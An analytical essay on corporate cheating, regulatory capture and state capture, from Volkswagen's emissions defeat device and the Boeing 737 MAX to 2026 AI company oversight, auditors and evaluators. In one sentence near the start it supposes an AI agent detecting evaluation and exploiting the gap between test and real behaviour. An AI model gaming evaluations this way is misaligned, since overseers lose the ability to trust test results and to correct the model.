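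In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. It had already agreed to a settlement of up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back cars and compensate their owners, and the scandal eventually cost it more than €30 billion. US courts sentenced an engineer, James Liang, to 40 months in prison and a manager, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years. American prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. His trial in Germany opened in 2024 and soon stopped because of his health. In 2025 a German court convicted four other former managers and engineers and sentenced two of them to prison. The people who went to prison mostly ranked below the top executives, as Coffee would have predicted.

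Decades before Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, Ford engineers tampered with cars undergoing federal emissions tests, and the company paid $7 million in penalties, according to Coffee. He doubted that Ford's senior managers had approved, partly because he thought nobody could rig such tests for long without being caught. Ford's engineers had to interfere with the test cars themselves, whereas Volkswagen built its cheat into the cars it sold, and it worked for about six years. Regulators wrongly assumed that behaviour in a test resembles behaviour outside it. An AI agent that can tell when it is being evaluated could exploit the same assumption.

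### Using the wording: Apple

Apple had less need to conceal its tax arrangements in Ireland because the Irish tax authority had agreed to them. Two Apple subsidiaries, incorporated in Ireland but managed from the United States, recorded the profits from sales across Europe and beyond. Irish law at the time based tax residence mainly on where a company was managed, and American law based it on where the company was incorporated, so the subsidiaries were tax resident in neither country. Irish tax rulings in 1991 and 2007 let them assign most of their profits to "head offices" that had no staff or premises. The European Commission calculated that one subsidiary paid tax at a rate of 0.005 per cent in 2014, or €50 on each million euros of profit.

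In 2016 the European Commission decided that Ireland had given Apple state aid that was illegal under EU law, meaning a selective advantage that distorts competition. It ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion plus interest. Ireland, which stood to receive the money, joined Apple in challenging the decision. A lower EU court annulled it in 2020, but the European Court of Justice upheld it in a final ruling in September 2024.

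The Commission won, but the outcome was a weak deterrent. Ireland, rather than Apple, had breached EU law, and Apple had to pay the unpaid tax with interest but no fine. If a company risks only having to return the gain, Becker's condition implies that it should try any arrangement that might survive in court. The recovery also went back only to 2003, so Apple kept whatever it had saved in the previous twelve years.

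### Changing jurisdiction: the overseas chip rule

Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The rules mainly covered where the chips went, so a Chinese AI laboratory could still rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced a bill against this practice in 2025, called it "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

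Uncertainty about enforcement may have given companies another way to evade export controls. A rule from November 2023 required a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiaries anywhere in the world. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate and broader regulation. Quartz (2026) links this announcement to the question of whether Chinese firms then acquired chips without the necessary licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS did not clarify until 31 May 2026 that the 2023 requirement had remained in force throughout.

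Renting chips, however, was apparently legal. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was still mapping the rentals in August 2026, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to them. In early November the model's developer, Moonshot AI, was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips in Europe as well. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) notes that US law still did not stop cloud providers from selling the company computing power.

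BIS (2026) introduced a rule, effective 19 November 2026, to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. According to a law firm's guide, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to a Chinese company, wherever the data centre is. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The same rule applies to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means above a processing-power threshold equal to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

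The drafters anticipated some obvious workarounds. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading chips across several buildings. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the chips might be sent on to other countries.

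The rule applies according to ownership instead of geography, so it addresses the specific workaround Chinese companies had been using. The US government took four years to reach this rule, and companies can plan around any threshold. Morrison Foerster already suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. The firm also expects disputes over BIS's statements about whether some of the earlier rentals were lawful, and it calls those statements contestable.

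### Whether enforcement changes conduct

The chip rule changed at least one company's plans. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre the week the rule was announced, according to two people quoted in The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The United States has little direct power over a company in Beijing, but it has power over Nvidia and over data centres that want to keep buying American chips. Moonshot therefore lost its suppliers without facing an American court.

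Companies also respond to rules they expect, sometimes in ways the government would not like. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that a week before the rule took effect, Chinese AI firms were hurrying to rent Nvidia chips abroad because they expected tighter limits. The abandoned deal shows that the rule had an effect, but not how much computing power Chinese companies will ultimately lose.

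Punishment sometimes leads a company to reform itself. Coffee mentions Mead Corporation, a paper company that pleaded no contest to price-fixing in 1976 and afterwards reconsidered how it rewarded its middle managers. This is only one company, but the change addressed the pressure that Coffee blamed for most corporate crime. Broader evidence is harder to interpret. After Enron, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on financial reporting and cost companies about $20 billion a year. The economists who studied Andersen's clients calculated that the law would pay for itself if it reduced the share of large companies committing fraud from 10 to 9 per cent, but they did not establish whether it had done so.

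Becker reports that people with experience of the courts commonly think raising the chance of conviction deters more crime than raising the punishment. If they are right, a government can weaken a law considerably without amending it, by prosecuting less. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in enforcing the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the law against bribing foreign officials, and the Justice Department resumed enforcement in June under narrower guidelines. In March Trump also pardoned the company behind the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, which a court had fined $100 million two months earlier for breaking anti-money-laundering law.

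Enforcement continued, however, as the case of Megaspeed shows. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to the official chronology given by ABC News, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

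Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and said he understood both sides. Such official reluctance lowers a company's chance of being punished for a breach, as concealment does, even though the legal penalty stays the same.

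## Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence leads its regulator to consistently favour the industry over the public interest. Companies have no need to evade rules that the regulator will not enforce. The regulator keeps its staff, budget and legal powers, but uses them less and less for the people it exists to protect.

Capture can happen without any crime. A bribe buys a particular decision, whereas a captured regulator may favour an industry for decades without anyone paying it. Lobbying is an attempt to persuade officials, and *The Power of K Street* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen) notes that in the United States the First Amendment protects it as part of the right of petition. Lobbying leads to capture only if it keeps moving policy away from the public interest. A regulator may also side with a company because the company is right. When a drug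 agency approves a medicine that works, the manufacturer gains a great deal, but so do the patients.

### Stigler's theory

The best-known theory of regulatory capture comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. An industry can profit from the government's power to compel people, which no company has. It might ask for subsidies, fixed prices, restrictions on rival products or a ban on new competitors. Stigler expected politically powerful industries to prefer keeping competitors out to receiving cash subsidies, because new firms would soon arrive to share the money.

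One of Stigler's examples was the American quota on imported oil, which raised the total cost of petroleum products by $5 billion or more a year. A cash subsidy of half that amount would have been worth as much to the oil industry. He thought voters would have rejected the quota in a direct and informed vote, so he had to explain how it survived.

Stigler's explanation was that the gains were concentrated and the costs dispersed. The United States had about 200 million people, so the quota cost each of them around $25 a year, too little to make studying oil policy worthwhile. An oil company could gain millions. According to ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago magazine, Stigler borrowed the economist Mancur Olson's idea that small, compact groups find it easier to organise. A politician who opposes the quota will make an enemy of the oil industry and win few votes, since hardly anyone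 chooses a candidate because of a $25 loss. The industry can reward a helpful politician with votes, campaign contributions or fundraising.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Limits were higher in states with more farm trucks, longer average rail journeys and better roads. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. A second test, on when states began to license 11 occupations such as barbers and dentists, went less well, as more than half of the relationships he measured were statistically insignificant.

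### A stricter test

Stigler thought that researchers should infer the purpose of a regulation from its effects. But nearly every regulation makes somebody richer, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that scholars have therefore diagnosed capture far too easily. They ask anyone who alleges it to do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
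2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended this shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

The first requirement, an account of the public interest, is hard to meet because people disagree about what that is. Engstrom (2013) notes that the usual definition of capture cannot work without one. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket using the aims Congress wrote into law. This makes the test easier to apply, but it does not help when an industry has influenced the law itself, which is a problem of state capture.

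The third requirement rules out some famous cases. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and historians later attributed this to established stations that wanted to keep competitors out. Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence. Listeners and radio manufacturers also supported the decision, so the stations had little need to.

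Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares, comes closest to passing their test. The board let no new airline join the major national carriers between its creation in 1938 and Stigler's article. Even in this case, they consider it hard to prove that the airlines caused this. They concede that such a strict standard may miss real cases. That may be acceptable in scholarship, but a government trying to prevent capture has to worry about influence it cannot prove.

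They also distinguish degrees of capture. Suppose that a regulation brings benefits *B*, imposes costs *K*, and loses a further amount *C* because of the industry's influence. In a slightly simplified form of their definition, capture is strong if

*C* > *B* − *K*

and weak otherwise. If a food safety rule brings benefits of $100 million at a cost of $60 million, and capture wastes $15 million, the public is still $25 million better off with the rule than without it. If capture wastes $50 million, the public would be better off with no rule, or with a new one. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same book, suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare.

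### How an industry influences its regulator

*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviewed the research, with an emphasis on utilities, and found little empirical evidence about the causes and consequences of capture. Moss and Carpenter thought this was still broadly true eight years later. Researchers have since learned more, mostly about jobs.

Campaign money usually reaches a regulator indirectly. Legislators set an agency's budget and powers, so a company that fails to persuade the agency can go to them. It is hard to show that contributions change how legislators vote. Stephen Ansolabehere and two colleagues reviewed about 40 studies in 2003, and in three cases out of four the contributions had no significant effect or the opposite of the expected one. Money may still work as a threat. An official who expects an industry to spend heavily against him might give way before it spends anything,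 leaving researchers no payment to study.

Jobs after leaving office are a subtler way to reward regulators. Between 2000 and 2018, 38 per cent of American insurance commissioners went to work in the insurance industry when their terms ended. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, by De Chiara and Schwarz, uses a mathematical model to explain why a firm might prefer to offer jobs rather than bribes. A bribe has to be secret, but everyone can see a former regulator in a well-paid post, so serving regulators learn that the industry rewards those who favour it. Nobody has to make an explicit deal, so investigators have little evidence to find.

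Some regulators clearly value the jobs they could take after leaving government. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) studied the payroll records of 23 million US federal employees. These employees face restrictions on their later jobs once their base salary passes a threshold, and unusually many earned just under it. In the agencies with the broadest powers and closest contact with high-paying industries, 32 per cent of regulators apparently held their pay down by about 5 per cent to avoid the restrictions. The study does not show that they did anything for the companies that might hire them.

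*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. These patents attracted fewer later citations, which suggests that they were worse and is evidence against the innocent explanation that examiners join firms with good inventions. The examiners were also lenient towards other firms near their future employer, as one would expect if they hoped for a job in a particular city.

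Former officials who become lobbyists are partly selling access. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, measured how the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator changed when that senator left office. The lobbyists lost their connection but kept their experience and knowledge of Congress. Their revenue fell immediately, by 24 per cent on average, and the drop lasted. According to an extract in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), revenue also fell in a small group of cases in which the senator left unexpectedly, which makes it unlikely that clients were leaving for some other reason. However, the study measures what clients will pay for a connection, and they could be overpaying.

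The prospect of a private job can also make officials stricter. Ed deHaan and colleagues studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, and reported in 2015 that this prospect generally led them to pursue cases harder, apparently to show their skill to future employers. Banning regulators from industry jobs might therefore remove a reason to do good work, besides making it harder to recruit people who understand the industry.

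A regulator also needs information that often only the industry has. In a chapter that Moss and Carpenter summarise, the political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that in complicated fields such as finance, even an entirely public-spirited regulator may end up with rules that favour companies, because it cannot write sensible rules without their data and expertise, and they choose what to provide. The result might still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. Splitting the regulator's work among several agencies, a common remedy for corruption, could increase this dependence on companies, because each agency would have even less expertise.

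Finally, regulators may come to see the world as the industry does, which the law professor James Kwak calls cultural capture. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised railways. He expected the commission to satisfy the public while doing very little, and to become more sympathetic to the railways as it aged. Writers have quoted his letter ever since as proof of capture, but as Carpenter and Moss observe, it proves only that one interested person predicted it. Cultural capture is the hardest kind to detect because the regulator sincerely agrees with the industry. Carpenter and Moss would count it as capture only if companies had deliberately set out to shape the regulator's views.

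### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new American airliners, has never had enough engineers to check each design part by part. For decades it has authorised some of the manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking. These employees used to report to the FAA, but a 2005 rule let large manufacturers select and manage them, and Boeing began doing so in 2009. Eventually about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and around 45 FAA staff oversaw them. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. In an internal survey that year, 39 per cent of the employees who responded reported undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of complaining.

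The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. In 2016 its engineers made MCAS much more powerful and let it act at low speeds, using data from a single sensor. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. Those officials had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual at the request of Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX. Boeing had a strong motive to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed time in a simulator.

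In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. An FAA analysis then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA did so two days later, after most other regulators had.

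It is debatable how much of this was capture. Prosecutors accused Boeing of deceiving the FAA, and a company would not need to deceive a regulator it had fully captured. The alleged deception is closer to Volkswagen's cheating. But congressional investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers on other safety questions after Boeing objected. Boeing had also lobbied for more delegation, and less than a month before the first crash, a new law required the FAA to make fuller use of it. Because Congress supported delegation, using the law as a measure of the public interest would excuse some of what went wrong.

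The criminal case ended without a conviction. In a deferred prosecution agreement of January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, but only $243.6 million of this was a criminal penalty and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. Prosecutors charged only one person, Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper compliance programme, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. A federal judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested a further $1.1 billion. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, although he wrote that he did not think dismissal served the public interest.

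The FAA's oversight of Boeing changed more than the company's criminal record did. In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and a law of December 2020 restored the agency's power to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf. But the FAA still lacked the staff to do all the work itself. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, every other week.

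### Why capture is usually partial and reversible

Airlines and trucking, two of the industries Stigler described as shielded from new competitors, lost that protection within a decade of his article. Senate hearings in 1975 drew attention to routes inside California, where the Civil Aeronautics Board had no authority and fares were roughly half those on similar routes between states. Most of the large airlines opposed deregulation, though United supported it. Alfred Kahn, an economist who became the board's chairman in 1977, began loosening its controls. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984. Congress opened trucking to competition in 1980, over the opposition of the established trucking companies and the main drivers' union.

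The airlines fought deregulation and lost, and Stigler's theory in its original form gives no reason to expect that loss. In Stigler's defense, they may have fought less hard because regulation was no longer worth much to them. They could not compete on price, so they had spent their profits on better service and higher wages. Stigler's famous line was still an overstatement, as another ProMarket article says while defending the value of his work.

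The dispersed public can win when an issue gets its attention. Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980, soon after journalists reported that homes at Love Canal in New York State stood on a chemical dump. The law makes polluters pay for cleaning up toxic waste, and the chemical industry vehemently opposed it. Regulators also respond to publicity. In Moss and Carpenter's book, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer report that mine safety inspectors became more aggressive after well-publicised disasters.

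Other safeguards work without a disaster. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and accept comments from anyone, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency's reasoning is poor. Consumer groups, local officials and rival industries can supply information that the regulated companies leave out. Capture is usually partial because an industry has to overcome several of these safeguards at once, and reversible because the people behind them do not depend on the industry for their information or their careers. But these safeguards may take a long time to work. Airline passengers overpaid for 40 years, which did no lasting harm, but the FAA's reforms came after 346 people had died.

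### AI companies and their overseers in 2026

The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX, but the US government's main arrangement with the leading AI companies gives it no comparable power. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX-owned xAI signed it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord contains voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

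In December the companies agreed to the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor its models' safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

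An auditor who relies on a company for both fees and information is in a weak position to criticise it. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, about half of it for work other than auditing. Both firms later collapsed, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred auditors of listed companies from selling most other services to the companies they audit. It also put independent directors in charge of hiring auditors. AI auditors will need similar protection, and probably more, because they lack long-established standards like those financial auditors apply.

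None of this proves that the companies have captured the government. Carpenter and Moss would require evidence that policy had moved away from the public interest and that the companies had caused the move. A government may also start with voluntary commitments because it does not yet know what to require. But it will then learn this largely from the companies, which is the situation McCarty describes.

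Some outside evaluators now have much better access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups can publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

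Such access makes evaluators less dependent on what a company chooses to tell them, but the company still has to allow it. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the bank examiners who work inside large American banks. Those examiners have legal powers from the government, yet a report that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned in 2009 found its examiners too deferential to the banks they supervised. The early signs from METR are better, as it published a critical review of Anthropic's risk report five days after the announcement. Redactions can reasonably protect trade secrets or dangerous technical details, but readers cannot easily tell whether a company has used them for anything else.

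AI companies and investors are also spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. The spending could deter other politicians from sponsoring such bills, even where the fund's candidates lose.

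AI companies disagree about regulation, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Such disagreement makes a regulator harder to capture, as it did in the airline industry when United Airlines supported deregulation. A follower of Stigler might suspect that Anthropic wants rules its smaller competitors could not afford to follow, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard a possible motive alone is not evidence of capture.

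## State capture by oligarchs and private interests

State capture means that private interests shape laws and rules themselves, often by corrupt means. A company is much safer if it gets the law rewritten than if it only captures its regulator, because a new minister or a determined judge could start enforcing the existing law again.

The idea of state capture comes from Hellman and Kaufmann, who worked on the former communist countries in the 1990s, one at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) and the other at the World Bank. *State Capture in Transition* distinguishes state capture, in which payments to officials change what the law says, from administrative corruption, in which payments change how officials apply it. People often call administrative corruption petty, but the bribes can be large and the officials senior.

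A brewery might bribe an inspector to overlook unpaid duty, or it might pay legislators to put a heavy tariff on imported beer. It has to bribe the inspector again every year, and each payment is a crime that somebody could report. Once the tariff is law, honest customs officers will enforce it without further bribes. Making officials more honest therefore does little to undo state capture.

State capture can extend to the courts, property rights, the central bank and elections, whereas regulatory capture, as Stigler described it, concerns the rules for a particular industry. Hellman and Kaufmann add that state capture need not break any law, because whoever controls lawmaking can decide what counts as a crime. They count some lobbying and campaign finance as this kind of "legal corruption". Including them makes the concept more realistic but harder to apply, because somebody has to judge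 which influence is undue. Carpenter and Moss found the same difficulty in research on regulatory capture.

### A survey of 22 countries

In 1999 the World Bank and the EBRD surveyed nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries that were moving from communism to a market economy. They asked managers whether private payments to officials had directly and significantly affected their business by influencing decisions in parliament, the executive, the criminal or civil courts, the central bank or political parties. They measured capture in each country by the share of firms that said yes. They also identified "captor firms", which had themselves paid officials to influence the rules.

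In countries with a lot of capture, captor firms grew more than twice as fast as other firms and were more than five times as likely to say that their property rights had become more secure. But firms as a whole grew less than half as fast as firms in countries with little capture, and the average firm's property was less secure. Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2000), in *Seize the State, Seize the Day*, estimate that capture reduced growth by about ten percentage points over three years. In countries with little capture, captor firms gained hardly anything. Firms also didn't seem to gain from administrative corruption, so bribery was profitable only where officials could sell laws and legal protection.

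The firms that bought influence were mostly new private ones trying to compete with the big companies left over from communism. Those older companies had inherited ties to the state and could influence the rules without paying. New firms whose property was poorly protected were almost twice as likely to buy influence as those with better protection. A firm that can't rely on a court to enforce its contracts has a strong reason to buy an official's protection, even if it would prefer an honest court.

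The survey depends on what managers believed and were willing to admit, and a single round can't establish causation. Captor firms may have grown because they bought laws, or fast-growing firms may have been the ones that could afford to buy them. The study controlled for other differences between firms and countries, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

State capture also occurs outside poor and post-communist countries. Hellman and Kaufmann describe a 2004 survey of executives in 104 countries, which found that many rich countries had little ordinary bribery but a good deal of state capture, once its quasi-legal forms were counted. Capture was low in Scandinavia and much higher in the United States.

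### Russia: the presidency subdues the oligarchs

Hellman and colleagues open their paper with a remark by Vladimir Putin. In July 2000, a few months after becoming Russia's president, he told a meeting of leading oligarchs that "you have yourselves formed this very state". The oligarchs were businessmen who had grown very rich in the 1990s, and they had helped to form the state.

In 1995 the Russian government was short of money, and a group of bankers offered it loans secured by shares in large state companies. The government auctioned the right to make each loan, but it let banks run auctions in which they had an interest. Oneximbank ran the auction for a 38 per cent stake in Norilsk Nickel, a metals company. The bank disqualified a rival that had offered $355 million and won with a loan of $170.1 million, barely above the minimum.

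If the government failed to repay, the lenders could sell the shares, and they sold them mostly to themselves. But they had to wait until after the 1996 presidential election, which the Communist candidate looked likely to win, so the bankers had a strong reason to keep Boris Yeltsin in office. They helped pay for his campaign, and Vladimir Gusinsky and Boris Berezovsky, who controlled two of the main television channels, gave him favourable coverage. Yeltsin's support in the polls had been below 10 per cent in January, but he won in July. Vladimir Potanin, the head of Oneximbank, then became a first deputy prime minister.

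The auctions may have mattered less to the economy than people often assume. The political scientist Daniel Treisman argued in 2010 that the stakes auctioned were a small part of the Russian stock market, that former Soviet managers gained more from privatisation than the oligarchs did, and that the oligarchs' companies later did much better than comparable state firms. Even if he is right, the bankers had shown they could set the terms on which the state sold its property.

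Putin ended this quickly. In June 2000 the police arrested Gusinsky, whose channel had criticised the government, and held him for three days. Gusinsky agreed to sell his media company to the state-controlled gas company Gazprom, prosecutors dropped the charges, and he left the country. The European Court of Human Rights later found that the authorities had used his detention to make him sell. Berezovsky also went into exile and gave up his stake in television. The other oligarchs understood that they could keep their property if they stayed out of politics.

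Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos, funded opposition parties anyway. The police arrested him in 2003, and the tax authorities sent Yukos enormous bills. In December 2004 the state auctioned off the company's main oil fields. A little-known firm won the auction, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that firm a few days later. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison.

The Russian presidency ended the oligarchs' hold over the state. But it also took over their television channels and some of their oil, and nobody in Russia was then strong enough to check the presidency.

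### South Africa: exposure with few convictions

Ajay, Atul and Rajesh Gupta, three brothers from India, built a business group in South Africa that included a son of Jacob Zuma, the country's president from 2009 to 2018. They profited mainly from appointments and contracts rather than new laws, so the case only loosely fits Hellman and Kaufmann's definition. Mcebisi Jonas, a deputy finance minister, said that in 2015 the family offered him R600 million and the post of finance minister if he worked with them. Allies of the family ran state companies such as Transnet, the freight railway, which ordered 1,064 locomotives in 2014. The price rose from R38.6 billion to R54.5 billion, and companies linked to the Guptas took large commissions. The brothers have denied wrongdoing.

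The bodies that should have stopped this were growing weaker. The tax authority lost many of its best investigators under a commissioner Zuma had appointed, and prosecutors brought hardly any cases. But Zuma could not remove or reward everyone. Thuli Madonsela, the Public Protector (an official who investigates misconduct in government), was at the end of a non-renewable seven-year term. In 2016 she called for a judicial inquiry and said that the Chief Justice should choose the judge, because Zuma could not credibly choose his own investigator. Zuma went to court to stop this and lost. Journalists published a large cache of emails from the Guptas' companies in 2017, and Zuma's own party made him resign in February 2018.

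The inquiry, led by the judge Raymond Zondo, heard more than 300 witnesses and reported in 2022 that state capture had tainted about R57 billion of public spending, nearly all of it at Transnet and the electricity company Eskom. Former president Zuma refused to keep testifying, and in 2021 the Constitutional Court sentenced him to 15 months in prison for contempt. More than 350 people died in the riots that followed his arrest, and he served about two months before his release on medical parole.

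Courts have been much slower to punish the network than the commission was to expose it. In October 2026 a court convicted two directors and some Gupta-linked companies of fraud and money laundering involving R107.5m, and set sentencing for December (Nemakonde, 2026, *Two directors, Gupta-linked companies convicted of R107.5m fraud, money laundering*). That is about 0.2 per cent of the spending that Zondo identified. The much larger case over the locomotives continues, after two former Transnet executives and their co-accused failed in November to have it struck off (Mabasa, 2026, *Molefe, Singh lose bid to have multibillion-rand Transnet corruption case struck off*). A smaller case, linked to a dairy project, collapsed in 2023, but prosecutors brought it back in June 2026 after an appeal court ruled for them (Mahamba, 2026, *R24.9m Nulane corruption case re-enrolled after 2025 SCA ruling*).

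The Gupta brothers left the country before the commission began its hearings. The United Arab Emirates refused to extradite two of them in 2023, and in September 2026 the head of South Africa's prosecuting authority was still promising to pursue them, according to *‘No one is immune’* (Njilo, 2026). Zuma will stand trial in 2027, but over a separate arms deal from the 1990s, according to *Zuma drops latest appeals, set to face long-delayed arms deal corruption trial* (Patel, 2026).

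South Africa has also been slow to fix the weakness the network exploited. Grange (2026), in *No procurement watchdog body yet, four years past State Capture report*, notes that the country still had no independent agency to fight corruption in public contracts. Zondo called its absence a barrier to accountability.

### Hungary: removal at an election

Businessmen gained a hold over politicians in Russia and South Africa, whereas in Hungary a politician captured the state and then made businessmen rich. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution on its own. Social Europe's *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains* (2026), an essay by the foreign policy expert Zsuzsanna Szelényi, reports that he had told supporters a year earlier that they needed money, ideology and votes to hold on to power. Within three years he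 had replaced the constitution, using the legal powers his majority gave him.

Fidesz called the result the System of National Cooperation. Gizińska's *Technocratic renewal* describes it as a centralised way of governing through political and economic networks. Companies close to the party won public contracts, and Lőrinc Mészáros, a former gas fitter from Orbán's home village, became the richest person in Hungary. State advertising supported pro-government media. The Mathias Corvinus Collegium, an educational foundation promoting the government's ideas, acquired €1.5 billion in publicly funded assets. Szelényi puts the cost of corruption at 2 to 4 per cent of GDP a year, which would be roughly €5 billion to €10 billion in today's economy.

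*What Orbán's departure means for Hungary and for Europe* (Csaky, 2026) reports that former Fidesz politicians or loyal allies held the offices that might have objected, including the presidency, the prosecutor general's office, the audit office, the media authority, the central bank and the highest courts.

Voters removed Orbán anyway on 12 April 2026. Preliminary results gave 138 of the 199 seats to Tisza, the party of the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar. Csaky describes Hungarian elections under Orbán as free but unfair, because the government used state resources for its campaigns and had tilted the electoral system in its own favour. But that system magnifies the lead of whichever party is largest, and in 2026 it turned Tisza's 53 per cent of the vote into 69 per cent of the seats, enough to change the constitution as freely as Fidesz had.

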